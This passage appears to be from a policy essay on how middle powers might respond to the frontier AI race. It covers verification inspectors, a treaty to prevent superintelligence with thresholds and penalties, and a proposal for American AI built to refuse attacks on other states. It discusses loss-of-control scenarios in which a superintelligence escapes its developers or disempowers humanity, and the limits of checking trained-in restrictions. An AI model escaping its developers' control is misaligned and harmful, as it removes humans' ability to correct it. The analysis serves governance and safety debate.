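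A programme could also train people to check whether others are keeping an agreement. Inspectors have to be able to tell an ordinary training run from a forbidden one, and people who have done large training runs should be better at this. The Astralis Foundation sees middle powers as possible independent evaluators and neutral verifiers. It cites as existing achievements the EU's binding rules for frontier companies, Britain's AI Security Institute and a research agenda that Singapore negotiated with scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere. None of these required a frontier model. A state with a frontier developer might be less acceptable as an inspector, because it would be examining its competitors.

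The last benefit is a seat in negotiations. According to the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, a partnership could influence international rules without leading the field, and would help prevent the United States or China from setting them alone. This is plausible because negotiators have to listen to a country that could break the agreement. But if being able to break an agreement earns a country a seat, every country that wants a seat has a reason to start a programme.

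For a country that mainly wants to make AI safer, testing and verification look like a better investment than a frontier developer, because they provide some of the same influence without adding a competitor. They don't help much if the United States and China refuse to negotiate at all, which is the situation the next proposal addresses.

### Preventing superintelligence instead of building it

Some researchers think middle powers should try to stop anyone from building superintelligence, including themselves. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives the reasoning. Once AI automates the main parts of AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. Without international coordination, the race then ends in one of three ways:

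- one side becomes powerful enough to defeat everyone else
- people lose control of the AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment
- a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's programme and starts a major war

Middle powers have little chance of winning such a race or of stopping it individually. They could ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the ally has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. If the chances of these were, for illustration, 50%, 70% and 80%, the wager would succeed 28% of the time. Even if it succeeded, the middle power would have no protection if its ally later chose to violate its sovereignty.

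A frontier programme wouldn't remove the danger of losing control, since a European superintelligence could escape its developers just as an American one could. The argument is therefore a challenge to Leicht's project as well as to importers.

The paper considers fast AI progress easier to forecast than most things, because access to AI would decide nearly everything else. By contrast, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects on international relations are very hard to predict, because both the technology and societies' responses are uncertain. The second view seems safer, because the three outcomes depend on automated research producing a lead that keeps growing, and the leading companies' own reports disagree about whether AI is speeding up their progress.

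A companion proposal describes a treaty that middle powers could start without the consent of either superpower. Countries would first sign up without taking burdensome action, and the treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily meet the GDP condition but have only about 9% of the world's people. The EU and India alone could just about meet both conditions.

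Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree on red lines for dangerous research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would range from tighter export controls, through sanctions and embargoes, to complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together, so that no single country faced all the retaliation. In extreme cases, the treaty would treat dangerous AI research as comparable to an armed attack and allow members to claim a right of self-defence.

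As the treaty grew, the disadvantages of staying outside would increase. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other, which would then be isolated as the last holdout.

The members would also need a way to check that nobody was building superintelligence. The proposal suggests borrowing one from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, is not the Adrien Abecassis who helped to write the blueprint. MIRI's agreement would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe uses of AI available. It relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, whereas the middle-power treaty is meant to work before either joins.

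MIRI argues that a halt to frontier AI development could work without every country if the participants controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Middle powers could control some of these through Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory chips. But American companies design most AI chips and own most of the data centres, and the superpowers might replace foreign suppliers within several years.

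The main objection is that Washington could pressure members into leaving one at a time, as in the earlier example of a pooled programme that collapses. Brookings expects that even a friendly industrial coalition could face licence conditions on chips, stricter cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. A coalition that compared American research to an armed attack would face much harsher measures. Supporters of the treaty accept that the first draft didn't address this problem. They suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but think the treaty would hold only if its members' leaders believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' existence.

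The objection is stronger if American or Chinese leaders think superintelligence is two to five years away, because they might then accept enormous economic losses to get it. The treaty would then depend on military threats against nuclear powers, which few governments would believe or want to make. Its members would also lose American and Chinese AI services from the start, long before they could be sure of preventing anything.

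The treaty is hard to combine with a frontier programme, because a country can't credibly demand a halt while racing to the frontier itself. Smaller models and research well below the red lines could continue. For now, training inspectors and looking for other governments that share the same fear would be a cheaper way to prepare, and would also be useful for an agreement led by the superpowers.

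### American systems that refuse to attack allies

Forethought proposes that a middle power that expects the United States to win the AI race should instead use its bargaining power now to get American superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush other countries. The AI could still make Americans far richer than everyone else, but it wouldn't attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. In the optimistic version, the United States gives up something it doesn't want to do anyway, and in return other countries cooperate economically and don't threaten its data centres.

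A promise like this has to hold even if the US government changes its mind, but a future government could retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. To rule that out, the United States would have to permanently hand political and military power to the AI, which Forethought admits might seem insane to Americans.

Checking the promise would be just as hard. Inspectors might confirm that developers had trained a particular model to refuse such orders, but they would also have to confirm that no combination of people and other AI systems could ever overpower that model. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war, which no test of the software can determine.

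It also mentions "kill switches", a cruder way to enforce an earlier bargain over access to frontier AI, which would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the bargain. Allies would at least know whether a switch existed. But the United States would have to give foreign governments the means to destroy its most important infrastructure, which is hard to imagine in peacetime.

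Smaller requests are more realistic. Middle powers could ask to see the rules developers write for the American government's AI systems, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These measures wouldn't bind a determined president, but outsiders could check some of them with methods testing institutes already use. Forethought advises making such requests early and constantly, because middle powers will have less to bargain with as the American lead grows.
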